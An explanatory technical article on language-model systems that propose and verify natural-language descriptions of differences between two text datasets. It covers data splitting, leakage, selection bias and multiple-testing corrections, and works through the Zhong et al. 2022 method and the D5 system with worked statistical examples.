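# Held-out data for language-model descriptions of how two datasets differ

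## What the proposer and the verifier do, and why they need different data

Analysts often have two large collections of text and want to know how they differ. An airline, for example, might have ten thousand passenger reviews of its own flights and ten thousand of a competitor's, and want to know what comes up more often in one set than in the other. Word counts reveal some differences, but they do badly with one such as "complains that the crew was dismissive", which passengers can phrase in hundreds of ways. A person would need weeks to read all the reviews. Since 2022, researchers have used language models for this task. One model reads some reviews from each set and describes, in plain language, ways in which the two sets seem to differ. A second model, or a person, then checks whether each description holds for individual reviews.

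The model that reads samples and writes descriptions is the *proposer*. The model or person that checks them is the *verifier*, though some papers call it a validator, a ranker or a discriminator. Each description is a *hypothesis*, which combines a property that a single review either has or lacks, such as "mentions family", with the claim that this property is more common in one dataset. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built the first system of this kind in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. They used a second model to check hypotheses on more samples because their proposer, GPT-3, could take in only a few at a time. Newer models can read far more text at once, but the work is still divided this way. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) typically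 show their proposer 20 pairs of samples. However much text the proposer reads, its hypotheses are guesses, and finding out how often each one holds requires a count over many samples.

It is less obvious which samples the verifier should count. The verifier can count the samples the proposer used to generate its descriptions, a larger pool that includes them, or samples the proposer was not given. Published systems differ, and the choice can change the result substantially.

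### From samples to a reported difference

The analyst starts by drawing reviews at random from dataset A (the airline's own) and dataset B (the competitor's), then puts perhaps 20 from each into a prompt and asks the proposer for properties that are more common in A. One prompt covers only a fraction of the data, so the analyst can repeat this with other reviews until there are a few dozen hypotheses. Each hypothesis must be checkable on a single review, as "mentions family" is. "The reviews of A are more varied" does not qualify, because variety is a property of the whole collection.

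Scoring comes next, and it takes most of the work. The verifier receives one hypothesis and one review and answers yes or no, so 60 hypotheses and 200 reviews make 12,000 separate judgements. The prompt should leave out which airline the review is about, just as Pope and colleagues hide from their verifier which of two models wrote a response. (A review that names its airline gives the game away regardless.)

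From the answers the analyst computes a *difference score* for each hypothesis: the share of reviews in A for which it holds, minus the share in B. Let v(h, x) be 1 if the verifier judges hypothesis h true of review x, and 0 if not, and let n_A and n_B be the numbers of reviews scored on each side. Then

$$d(h) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{x \in A} v(h,x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{x \in B} v(h,x)$$

If 45 of 100 reviews of A mention family and 25 of 100 reviews of B do, the score is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The score ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, call the same quantity "validity" and allow degrees of certainty instead of only yes or no. For the hypothesis "mentions about family", the sentence "My daughter loves me" gets a value near 1 and "I'm going to school" gets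 a value near 0.

Filtering removes hypotheses whose scores are too small to matter or to distinguish from chance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a language model mark each document 0 or 1 and counts a difference as valid if it is above 1%, while Pope and colleagues apply a statistical test. The remaining hypotheses go into the report, usually with their scores.

These steps use data for three purposes, and a careful design uses a separate set of samples for each. The proposer may see only the *proposal set*. The verifier scores the hypotheses on the *verification set*, which the analyst also uses to filter them. The analyst uses the *final test set* only once, after filtering, to report how large the surviving differences are.

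Splitting the data leaves less for each step. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same problem in political science, where researchers read documents to invent categories and then measure effects on those categories. It recommends an even split between discovery and testing as a default. Using more documents for discovery allows finer categories but leaves fewer for testing, which makes the estimate less precise. Halving the test data increases the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) by about 41%. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) adds that a different random split can lead to different selections and conclusions.

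### An accident in twenty reviews

Suppose that 30% of passengers mention family in their reviews, whichever airline they flew with. The analyst draws 100 reviews of each airline and shows the proposer 20 from each set. By chance, 10 of the 20 reviews of A mention family, but only 3 of the 20 reviews of B do. The proposer lists "mentions family" for A, which is reasonable given the reviews in its prompt. Among the 80 reviews of each airline left out of the prompt, 24, or 30%, mention family.

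| Reviews scored | Share in A | Share in B | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 seen on each side | 10/20 = 0.50 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| All 100 on each side | 34/100 = 0.34 | 27/100 = 0.27 | 0.07 |
| The 80 unseen on each side | 24/80 = 0.30 | 24/80 = 0.30 | 0 |

The middle row is a weighted average of the other two. If f is the fraction of scored reviews that the proposer has seen, the score on all the reviews equals f times the score on the seen reviews plus (1 − f) times the score on the unseen ones, here 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.07. Scoring on all the data therefore shrinks the accidental difference but doesn't remove it. With 10,000 reviews a side, the same 20 would add only 0.0007, which an analyst could reasonably ignore. With 100 a side, they add 0.07, seven times a 1% threshold.

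If 30% of reviews in both A and B have a certain property, the chance that 20 reviews of A contain at least seven more cases than 20 reviews of B is about 1.2%. But the proposer can notice any property, such as a mention of food, legroom, or Denver, or the use of exclamation marks. If 100 unrelated properties have that same 30% rate, the chance that at least one of them shows such a gap is about 70%. Because the proposer's task is to find gaps, it lists the properties that happen to show one in the sample.

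Real unseen reviews would rarely give a score of exactly 0, because they also vary by chance. With 80 reviews from each dataset, the score is typically within about 0.07 of the true value. But this variation is unrelated to why the proposer wrote the hypothesis, so it raises the score as often as it lowers it.

### Four sources of error

The airline example isolates *overlap*, the presence of the same samples in the proposal set and the verification set. Fresh data removes this error entirely. Egami and colleagues warn that even well-meaning analysts can mistake noise for a real effect when they use the same documents for discovery and testing. They think text makes this worse because it offers so many possible categories and people find it easy to justify a category afterwards. Overlap is one form of *leakage*, which is any route by which information from the verification data, or its group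 labels, reaches the hypotheses or the verifier. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gathered reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, and its taxonomy lists testing on the training data first. Some recent systems avoid overlap by design. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), for instance, a language-model judge tests whether hypotheses about two models generalise by scoring them on held-out pairs of responses.

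*Selection bias* remains even when the proposer and verifier use separate data. Suppose the proposer writes 60 false hypotheses, each about a property that 30% of reviews have on both sides. The verifier scores all 60 on 80 fresh reviews a side. Each score is 0 on average, with a standard error of about 0.07, but if the scores vary independently, the largest of the 60 will average about 0.17. An analyst who reports the winner with that score reports a nonexistent difference of 17 percentage points, even though the proposer saw none of these reviews, because the same scores were used both to pick the winner and to describe it. The final test set corrects this by providing further reviews that are opened only after the pick, on which the winner's score averages 0 again. It can be used only once, because an analyst who looks at the final scores, rewords a few hypotheses and scores them again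 has turned it into a second verification set.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* how far selection can distort a result. Using all their brain scans of people looking at pictures, they picked out the voxels (small cubes of brain volume) that responded differently between conditions. They then split the scans into odd and even runs, trained a decoder on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The decoder identified both the kind of object in the picture and the task the person was doing with more than 90% accuracy. Its accuracy was just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. The held-out half didn't prevent this because the voxel selection had already used it. When they chose the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also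 fell to chance, while accuracy for the object dropped to about 75% and remained significant, so the circular analysis had produced one spurious finding and exaggerated another. Of the 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 in five leading journals, 57 contained at least one analysis that was circular in this way.

*A split on the wrong unit* is harder to notice, because the two sets have no sample in common. For example, suppose a snowstorm strands one flight of airline A, and 40 of its passengers write reviews. If the analyst assigns individual reviews at random, about 20 go to the proposal set and 20 to the verification set. The proposer writes "mentions a snowstorm", and the verifier confirms it on the held-out reviews. The score is accurate for these reviews, but it is weak evidence about the airline because they all come from one flight. If the analyst had assigned whole flights to one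 set or the other, the storm could not have appeared in both.

Kapoor and Narayanan count such dependence as leakage unless the claim is about a population with the same dependence. They cite a histopathology study that had observations of the same patients in its training and test data, although its claim was about new patients. Adding reviews fixes this error only if they come from new flights. Pope and colleagues compare two models on shared prompts, so their unit is a prompt with all its responses.

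New data cannot correct a verifier that misapplies the hypothesis. Suppose the verifier accepts a share s of the examples that have the property and a share f of those that don't. If the property holds for a share p_A of dataset A, the verifier will accept a share s·p_A + f·(1 − p_A) of that dataset. When s and f are the same in both datasets, the measured difference is (s − f)(p_A − p_B), where p_B is the share of dataset B with the property. These errors only shrink the score, so with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true difference of 0.20 is measured as 0.16, and a true difference of 0 stays at 0.

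Held-out data does not correct for a verifier that makes more errors on one dataset than on the other. Suppose airline A sells a "family-size snack box", and the verifier counts it as a mention of family. If 30% of each airline's reviews do mention family, and the verifier wrongly accepts 20% of the remaining A reviews and none of the remaining B reviews, the property scores 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14 instead of 0. Fresh reviews mention the same snack boxes, so the error recurs, and a larger sample makes it look more certain. Pope and colleagues treat their verifier as a "noisy measurement device" and use blinding, held-out data and statistical corrections. These protect well against noise but don't catch a consistent misreading. To catch one, somebody has to read individual samples and compare their own judgement with the verifier's. Egami and colleagues make checking that a label fits the texts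 under it a separate task, and want researchers to finish it before they open the test set.

### Testing many hypotheses at once

Most filters rely on a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. *Statistical Significance Tests* (Cox, 1982) gives the example of 100 patients who each try a drug and a placebo, of whom 60 do better on the drug. If the two were equally good, 60 or more would do so with probability 0.029. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The chance difference in the 20 reviews, 10 cases against 3, has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, so it would pass.

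If 60 false hypotheses are tested, three on average will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of hypotheses, so each of the 60 must reach 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Cox describes the same adjustment as multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of effects examined. In his illustration, a drug trial shows no overall difference, but older women at one of two centres show a difference with a p-value of about 0.05. They are one of eight subgroups, so the corrected value is about 0.4, which is no evidence of a real difference. Small real differences often fail this stricter test too.

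Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a looser standard. Their *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported differences that are not real, counted as zero when the analyst reports none. To hold it at a level q across m hypotheses, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/m) × q, and keeps the first i hypotheses. They apply this to a heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons. Bonferroni sets the limit at 0.0033 and keeps three results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also keeps a fourth, the drop in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 is below 4/15 × 0.05, or about 0.013. Their proof assumes independent tests, but a proposer may write overlapping descriptions, such as "mentions children" and "mentions family", whose tests are not independent.

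Neither correction can replace fresh data. Both need the number of hypotheses being tested, and Benjamini and Hochberg assume that the analyst knows the list in advance. A proposer that lists 60 hypotheses has already passed over every property that looked the same on both sides of the prompt, and nobody can count those. If the verifier then scores the 60 on the same reviews, dividing the significance threshold by 60 corrects for too few hypotheses, but 60 is the right number if the verifier uses reviews that the proposer has not seen.

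The principle is much older than language models. In a 1956 article, translated as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (2014), the Dutch psychologist De Groot separated exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests them. He allowed researchers to run statistical tests while exploring, as long as they understood that such tests "do not have evidential impact". *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), which reviews the same problem in particle physics, credits the distinction to the statistician John Tukey. It calls data splitting, which uses one portion of the data to select and an independent portion to test, the oldest and simplest solution.

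Statisticians can also test a hypothesis on the data that suggested it by adjusting the p-value for how the hypothesis was selected. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents that choose an analysis after inspecting the data, which can invalidate an ordinary p-value even when the agent was not looking for a favourable result. In one simple case, the corrected value is 2p − p², the probability that the smaller of two independent p-values is at most p when neither effect is real. This turns 0.05 into 0.0975. Such a correction depends on how the choice was made, which is hard to specify for a model that has read 40 reviews and produced a sentence. Splitting the data doesn't require specifying this, but it prevents the agent from using the reserved reviews for ideas.

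## Zhong et al. (2022): choosing the best of 60 descriptions

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, the preprint of the paper that introduced the method, define a good description through a guessing task. A person gets one text from each dataset, plus a description such as "is more positive", and has to work out which text came from which dataset. The better the description, the more often the person is right. Call the datasets D₀ and D₁, and let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people consider that x₁ fits the description better than x₀ does, and 0 if not. The "classification accuracy" of the description is then

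$$CA(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim D_0,\; x_1 \sim D_1}\left[h(x_1, x_0)\right]$$

A useless description has an accuracy of 0.5, and one that separates the datasets perfectly has an accuracy of 1. Judging texts in pairs allows comparative descriptions, such as "is longer in sentence length". For a yes-or-no property, if a pair counts as one half when both texts have the property or neither does, the accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the difference score. A property found in 45% of one dataset and 25% of the other therefore has a difference score of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.60.

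### From two datasets to five descriptions

The version of GPT-3 in this study could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so each prompt holds five texts from each dataset. Five random texts may not show the difference, because even the best description will be false of some texts in D₁. Zhong and colleagues therefore fine-tune RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, to predict which dataset a text belongs to, and rank the texts by the model's confidence. They draw ten random sets of texts from the top 5% of this ranking, ten from the top 20% and ten from all the texts. GPT-3 completes each of the 30 prompts twice, which gives 60 hypotheses.

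Each prompt ends with an unfinished sentence that begins "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 tends to add a second claim about group 0, which would give the verifier two claims to check at once. To prevent this, Zhong et al. block words such as "group" and cut the completion at the first comma or full stop.

The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, which they also fine-tuned. It reads one text from each dataset and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It then answers again with the two texts swapped. If V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score of description s on one pair is

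$$\hat{h}_s(x_1, x_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1) + 1\right)$$

A verifier that outputs "yes" regardless of the order scores ½, which is no better than chance. The system averages this score over 400 random pairs, ranks the 60 hypotheses and outputs the top five. Human judges would be too expensive for this step. In a talk on the paper, Zhong and colleagues put the cost of human scoring at about $10 per description for 100 pairs, or about $2,400 for 60 descriptions and 400 pairs.

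The system has no minimum score. Given two random halves of the same dataset, it would still output five descriptions of how they differ.

### Which texts the verifier scores

Neither the main text nor the appendices describe any separation between the texts in the prompts and the texts in the 400 pairs. Zhong and colleagues write only that they use random pairs to avoid processing the entire datasets, which suggests that they drew the pairs from all the data. The question can't be settled from the released code either, because their repository, *DescribeDistributionalDifferences*, has separate examples of the proposer and the verifier but not the code for the whole pipeline, which they explain they did not have time to polish for release.

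Direct overlap would do little harm here because each hypothesis comes from only five texts per side. One of the paper's datasets has 5,000 texts in each class, so those five texts are 0.1% of a class. The smallest datasets are probably the clusters of similar Wikipedia sentences, which average about 156 sentences each. Even in those, the five sentences could raise accuracy by at most about 0.016.

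The classifier is a more serious source of leakage because it can pass on information from every text it was trained on. Suppose an analyst has 100 reviews of each airline, and exclamation marks happen to appear in 36 reviews of A and 26 of B, although customers of both use them equally often in the long run. A classifier trained on all 200 reviews can learn to associate exclamation marks with A. It then ranks such reviews near the top, so the proposer receives five A reviews with exclamation marks and five B reviews without any. The proposer writes "uses exclamation marks", and the verifier, scoring the same 200 reviews, finds a difference of 0.10.

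Leaving the ten displayed reviews out of the count lowers the difference to 31/95 − 26/95, or about 0.05, but the remaining reviews are no longer a random sample, because the classifier picked out some of the most typical ones. If the difference were real, leaving them out would make the score too low. The analyst instead has to split the data before training the classifier, and train it on the proposal set alone.

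The paper does not specify which texts the classifier was trained on. The code notes for the 2023 successor, by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, describe training RoBERTa classifiers to predict the source of each sample and using them to score how representative each sample is. The plural "classifiers" is consistent with each one ranking only texts it was not trained on, though the notes do not state this. That would stop a classifier from being confident about a text merely because it had memorised the label, but it would not stop the leak, because the labels of all the texts would still influence which ones the proposer sees.

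This matters less with larger datasets. For a property that 30% of texts have, two datasets typically differ by chance by about 0.065 with 100 texts in each, but only 0.009 with 5,000. The classifier also cannot have influenced 20 of the 60 hypotheses, because their ten prompts were drawn from all the texts without using it.

### The best of 60 worthless descriptions

Selection bias would affect the top scores even if every text in the 400 pairs were new. If all 60 descriptions were worthless, each would have a true accuracy of 0.5. The score on one pair lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the standard error of the average over 400 pairs is at most 0.5/√400 = 0.025.

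Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution as

$$\left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

For n = 60 this is about 2.32, so the best of the 60 descriptions would be expected to score

$$0.5 + 2.32 \times 0.025 \approx 0.56$$

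That is about 223 correct pairs out of 400, where guessing would give 200. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives an exact integral for the expected value at each rank. By that integral, the expected score of the fifth-best of 60 is about 1.43 standard errors above the mean, or 0.54, so all five descriptions that the system outputs would look slightly better than chance.

This calculation assumes that the 60 scores vary independently, which is unlikely because proposers generate repetitive descriptions. In a small trial for the 2023 successor, Zhong and colleagues found that about a third of GPT-3's valid hypotheses were variations on another valid one. But repetition changes the result very little. If the 60 descriptions amounted to only 20 distinct ideas, the expected best score would still be about 0.55.

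The standard error of 0.025 also assumes that the verifier always picks one of the two texts. Ties lower it, and a property such as "mentions family" produces many ties. If 30% of texts on each side have the property, the standard error is about 0.016 and the best of 60 descriptions would score about 0.54, which corresponds to a difference score of 0.075. The standard error can exceed 0.025 when the datasets are small, because the pairs reuse texts and so are not independent. With 100 texts a side, for example, 400 pairs use each text about four times.

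The most important assumption is that every description is worthless. If one description has a true accuracy of 0.8 and the rest are near 0.5, it will be chosen because it is the most accurate, and its score will be too low about as often as too high. Selection bias is therefore a small problem when the datasets differ obviously and a large one when they barely differ.

A stricter threshold would screen out most descriptions that score well by chance. Under the assumptions that give 0.56, a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests would require a score of about 0.58. A final test of the five winners on 400 new pairs each would take 2,000 comparisons, while the ranking took 24,000.

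### A benchmark with known answers

Zhong and colleagues tested each system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class, for example as "is about sports". The system had to describe how the positive texts differ from the negative ones. The researchers then rated its top five descriptions against the human ones without knowing which system had written them. The table shows the number of tasks in which the best-rated description had mostly the same meaning as a human one, or a close meaning.

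| System | Best of the top five | Top-ranked description only |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 (175B), with re-ranking | 41 of 54 (76%) | 32 (59%) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 (13B), with re-ranking | 33 (61%) | 24 (44%) |
| Untuned GPT-3 (13B), with re-ranking | 17 (31%) | 11 (20%) |
| Untuned GPT-3 (13B), no re-ranking | 4 (7%) | 3 (6%) |
| Descriptions from the fine-tuning data only, with re-ranking | 10 (19%) | 7 (13%) |

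Re-ranking alone raises the untuned 13B model from 7% to 31%, so picking the highest-scoring descriptions does find better ones, even though it also inflates their scores. The last row is a check for another kind of leakage. Zhong et al. had fine-tuned the proposer on 302 descriptions written with GPT-3's help, and some of these might have matched the benchmark's answers. A proposer limited to that list succeeds on 19% of tasks, so memorisation cannot explain most of the 61% or the 76%.

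The order within the top five is much less reliable. The best system's top-ranked description had mostly the same meaning as a human one in 13 tasks, and at least one of its top two did in 26. Chance is probably one reason, since two descriptions whose true accuracies differ by a few hundredths can easily swap places on 400 pairs. Verifier errors are probably another, since even the human descriptions scored well below 1 when the verifier applied them. Zhong et al. conclude that re-ranking is imperfect.

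On such a benchmark, the human description partly serves the purpose of held-out data. The people who wrote it did not choose it for its score on the 400 pairs, so there is no particular reason to expect a hypothesis that won through an accident in those pairs to match it. If most of the system's winning hypotheses had been accidents, the system could not have come close to the human description in 41 of 54 tasks.

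The comparison is still only a partial substitute for held-out data. It shows how often the system finds the expected difference, but it does not correct any description's accuracy score. It also gives credit if one of the five descriptions is good, regardless of the other four. In one task, where the positive class is questions about an entity, the highest-rated of the five was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'". Scoring that description on new pairs would help explain its high rating. If the score fell to 0.5, that would suggest chance, while a score that stayed high would suggest a consistent verifier error or an odd but real pattern.

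The human descriptions can also be wrong. Researchers had used the SUBJ dataset to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the objective class as film plot summaries and the subjective class as film reviews, and the authors rated both descriptions as unrelated to the human ones. They then reread the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the subjective sentences came from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the objective ones, which the paper called only "mostly" objective, came from IMDb plot summaries. Two of the six descriptions counted as complete failures for the best system were therefore better than the human descriptions.

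### When nobody knows the answer

The two sets of texts in each benchmark task also differ greatly by design, because somebody sorted them into classes. The uses that motivate the method are harder. For example, Zhong and colleagues suggest asking how public opinion on Twitter changed from one year to the next, a question with no reference answer. In the 2023 successor, Zhong and colleagues call comparison with human-written references infeasible when the aim is to discover unknowns. Without a reference, the main evidence for a description is the score used to select it.

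For ten of the Wikipedia clusters, Zhong et al. (2022) also had crowdworkers judge the pairs in place of the verifier. The system's descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.80, against 0.77 for descriptions by one of the paper's authors, who had read 20 sentences from each cluster. That author also picked the system's best description from its top five, which helped the system somewhat, but 0.80 is far above what choosing among 60 worthless descriptions would produce.

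Zhong et al. used new texts to check another of the system's results, that the spam messages in a popular dataset contain more hyperlinks than the other messages. They gave ten of their own research messages that contained links to a classifier trained on that dataset. It labelled all ten as spam, but when they removed the links, it labelled none as spam. This is good evidence that the classifier relies on links, although it doesn't measure how much more common links are in spam.

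Each of these checks took work specific to one result, whereas a split works for any pair of datasets large enough to divide. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) later applied the method with a split. It uses a proposer and a verifier to describe where a language model's predictions of brain responses go wrong, and draws the verifier's pairs from a held-out set.

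## The D5 system: an exploration half and a validation half

The 2023 successor to this system does split its data. Zhong and colleagues call it D5 (goal-driven discovery of distributional differences via language descriptions). An analyst gives D5 two corpora (collections of texts) and a plain-language research goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs from what patients wrote after taking each. The system returns a list of "discoveries", for example that patients on drug A mention paranoia more often.

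To try it out, they assembled OpenD5, a collection of 675 such problems from business, politics, the arts, health and machine learning, with an average of about 17,000 texts per problem. They favoured questions they could not answer themselves, so OpenD5, unlike the 2022 benchmark, has no human descriptions to compare the output with. Instead, they split each corpus into an exploration half, which the system may read, and a validation half, which they reserve for evaluators. They liken this to the division between training and test data in machine learning.

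### The automatic filter uses the exploration half

The proposer is a version of GPT-3. Its prompt contains some texts from each exploration half, the research goal and a few example hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues sample from it until they have 60 distinct hypotheses about corpus A, then repeat the process for corpus B. The verifier is Flan-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to imitate human raters. It reads one hypothesis and one text, and its probability of answering "yes" is the score.

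A reader could easily assume that Flan-T5 scores the hypotheses on the validation half. It scores them on the exploration half, the same one the proposer's texts came from. Zhong and colleagues define two versions of the difference score, one for the model and one for people:

$$V'(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A_{\text{expl}}}[T'(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B_{\text{expl}}}[T'(h,x)]$$

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A_{\text{val}}}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B_{\text{val}}}[T(h,x)]$$

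Here T′ is Flan-T5's probability and T is the average rating from three crowdworkers. The system discards every hypothesis whose V′ has a p-value above 0.001 and outputs the rest as discoveries. Only V uses unseen texts, and it is computed only by people. Pope and colleagues' automatic verifier, by contrast, scores held-out texts.

The system filters discoveries only on the exploration half, so however much it filters, a later human test on the validation half is still fair. The weakness is that a discovery no person has tested has never been checked on unseen data.

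Direct overlap adds little to V′ in a large corpus. The paper's example prompt has about 24 texts, or 12 a side if the sides are equal, and an exploration half of average size has about 4,250 texts a side, so the overlap can raise a score by about 0.003 at most. But some problems are much smaller. One group compares the 100 most positive news items on a topic with the 100 most negative, which leaves 50 a side for exploration, so 12 texts a side are 24% of what the verifier scores. Zhong and colleagues' code can also use classifiers to pick the prompt's texts, as the 2022 system did, so information from the rest of the exploration half can reach the proposer.

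Filtering with the verifier produces better hypotheses. Zhong and colleagues show this on SynD5, a set of 300 artificial problems with known answers, built from texts that GPT-4 and Claude wrote. In a typical problem, corpus A is all in English and corpus B all in French, while most of A is about sport and B leans towards art. The research goal is only to find differences in topic, so the language difference is irrelevant. With GPT-4 as the proposer and the goal in the prompt, another language model judged that the system's output matched the correct answer in 23% of problems with the verifier and 6% without it. Without the goal, the figures were 9% and 2%.

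SynD5 does not measure how much V′ overstates a difference. Each corpus has only ten texts, which all fit in one prompt, so here comparison with the known answer guards against accidental differences, as comparison with the human descriptions did in 2022.

### Twenty-one discoveries out of 3,296

On OpenD5, the system produced 3,296 discoveries across 402 of the 675 problems. Zhong and colleagues could not afford to have people check them all. They spent about $1,500 on crowdworkers to test 21 discoveries, or roughly $71 each. At that rate, testing all 3,296 would have cost about $235,000.

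They picked the 21 properties by hand. Each had to be relevant, represent a plausible use of the system and need no expert knowledge to judge. It also had to seem likely to reach a small p-value with fewer than 200 texts from the validation half. They chose the number of texts for each property so that the model's score, if accurate, would give a p-value of 0.005. The crowdworkers saw a property and a text, but not the name of the corpus, and answered on a scale from "Certainly Yes" (1) through "Neutral" (0.5) to "Certainly No" (0).

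Thirteen of the 21 results passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%, but this count does not quite fit the reported p-values. The largest p-value among the 13 is 0.0703, for the discovery that headlines from 2010 mention disasters and crimes more often than those from 2014. The limit for the 13th of 21 results is 13/21 × 0.10, or about 0.062. If the other eight p-values were all larger than 0.0703, the procedure would have kept only 12 results, since the 12th p-value, 0.029, is below its limit of 0.057.

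Zhong and colleagues most likely ran the procedure with 15 surviving discoveries and later left two out. The first version of their paper, posted in February 2023, reports 15 survivors and a cut-off of 7%, though its text describes only 13. The limit for the 15th of 21 results is 15/21 × 0.10, or about 0.071, and 0.0703 falls just under it. The October revision gives the total as 13 without accounting for the other two. Removing those two from the list of tests as well would not solve the problem, because the limit would then be 13/19 × 0.10, or about 0.068, which is below 0.0703. The discrepancy matters little, since the only discovery in doubt has a human score of 0.03.

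More importantly, the 10% rate applies only to the 21 discoveries that people tested. It can't be extended to the other 3,275, because Zhong and colleagues chose the 21 partly for looking likely to pass. If they had instead drawn 21 at random and 13 had passed, a reader could infer that between about 41% and 79% of the full list would pass a similar test.

Chance probably accounts for few of the untested discoveries. With 120 hypotheses per problem, the system tested about 81,000. If all of them were false and the verifier had scored them on fresh texts, a threshold of 0.001 would have let through about 81. Overlap and the classifiers would add some, but hardly thousands. A bigger concern is that the filter sets no minimum size for a difference. With 4,250 texts from each corpus, a gap of about three percentage points is enough to pass, and a verifier that misclassifies texts slightly more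 often in one corpus than in the other can easily produce a gap that large.

### Why all 13 scores fell

For each of the 13 discoveries, Zhong and colleagues report the model's score on the exploration half and the human score on the validation half. In the first version, they also give an AUC, the probability that a random text from the first corpus fits the description better than a random one from the second, with a tie counting as one half.

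| Property, and where it is more common | Model, exploration half | People, validation half | Human p-value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture (one cluster of Wikipedia texts) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.0003 | 0.73 |
| Vivid imagery and metaphors (one cluster of poems) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.65 |
| Lack of legroom (Air Canada's low-price subsidiary, against Air Canada) | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.68 |
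| Physical activity (SNLI, against MNLI, two language datasets) | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.64 |
| Fair treatment of immigrants (Obama's speeches, against Trump's) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 0.73 |
| Business and finance keywords (tweets by bots, against people's) | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.029 | 0.61 |
| Coronavirus (headlines from 2020, against 2019) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.0001 | 0.65 |
| Informal tone (inputs only the MNLI-trained model got right, against only the SNLI-trained one) | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.62 |
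| Positive or uplifting language (inputs only Tk-Instruct got right, against only GPT-3 Curie) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| Illegal immigrants as criminals (Trump's speeches, against Obama's) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.006 | 0.62 |
| Violence or aggression (1980s lyrics, against 1970s) | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.58 |
| Children or family (women's happy moments, against men's) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.00001 | 0.56 |
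| Disasters and crimes (headlines from 2010, against 2014) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.070 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.12 | | 0.64 |

Every score fell, and the average dropped by more than half. The model scored texts from the half the proposer had read, while people scored new texts, so both the texts and the raters changed. Either overfitting or the change of raters could have lowered the scores.

The samples were probably too large for overfitting to be the main cause. The model's p-value for "children or family" is about 8 × 10⁻⁹, which puts its score of 0.11 about 5.7 standard errors above zero, so one standard error is about 0.02. Most of the other rows give a similar figure. That is roughly the standard error that 1,000 yes-or-no judgements per side would produce for a property that 30% of texts have. Even if those 1,000 included all 12 texts per side from the prompt, the 12 could add only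 about 0.01 to the score.

Selection can add more, but not enough to explain the average fall of 0.18. By the formula used for the best of 60 descriptions in the 2022 system, the highest score among a million independent worthless hypotheses would average about 4.9 standard errors above zero, or 0.10 here. In ten of the 13 rows, the fall is more than six times the standard error of the model's score. The human scores are noisier because they rest on fewer than 200 texts, but that noise would raise some scores and lower others. Keeping only significant results would, if anything, have raised the human average, so the average for all 21 was probably below 0.12.

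The AUC values are also evidence against overfitting. For a yes-or-no property with difference score d, the AUC is (1 + d)/2, the same formula as for classification accuracy in the 2022 system. A difference of 0.12 would give an AUC of 0.56, but the actual average was 0.64, which corresponds to a difference of 0.27, close to the model's 0.29. Zhong and colleagues computed the AUC on the validation half, but their description doesn't make clear whether they used human ratings or the model's scores. If they used human ratings, people ranked the texts about as well as a difference of 0.27 would allow, and the human scores were low largely because raters were cautious. A rater who answers "Likely Yes" and "Likely No" instead of "Certainly Yes" and "Certainly No" halves the score without changing the order of the texts. If they used the model's scores, these held up well on unseen texts. The comparison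 is rough because the model's scores are graded too, but in either case something other than overfitting caused most of the fall.

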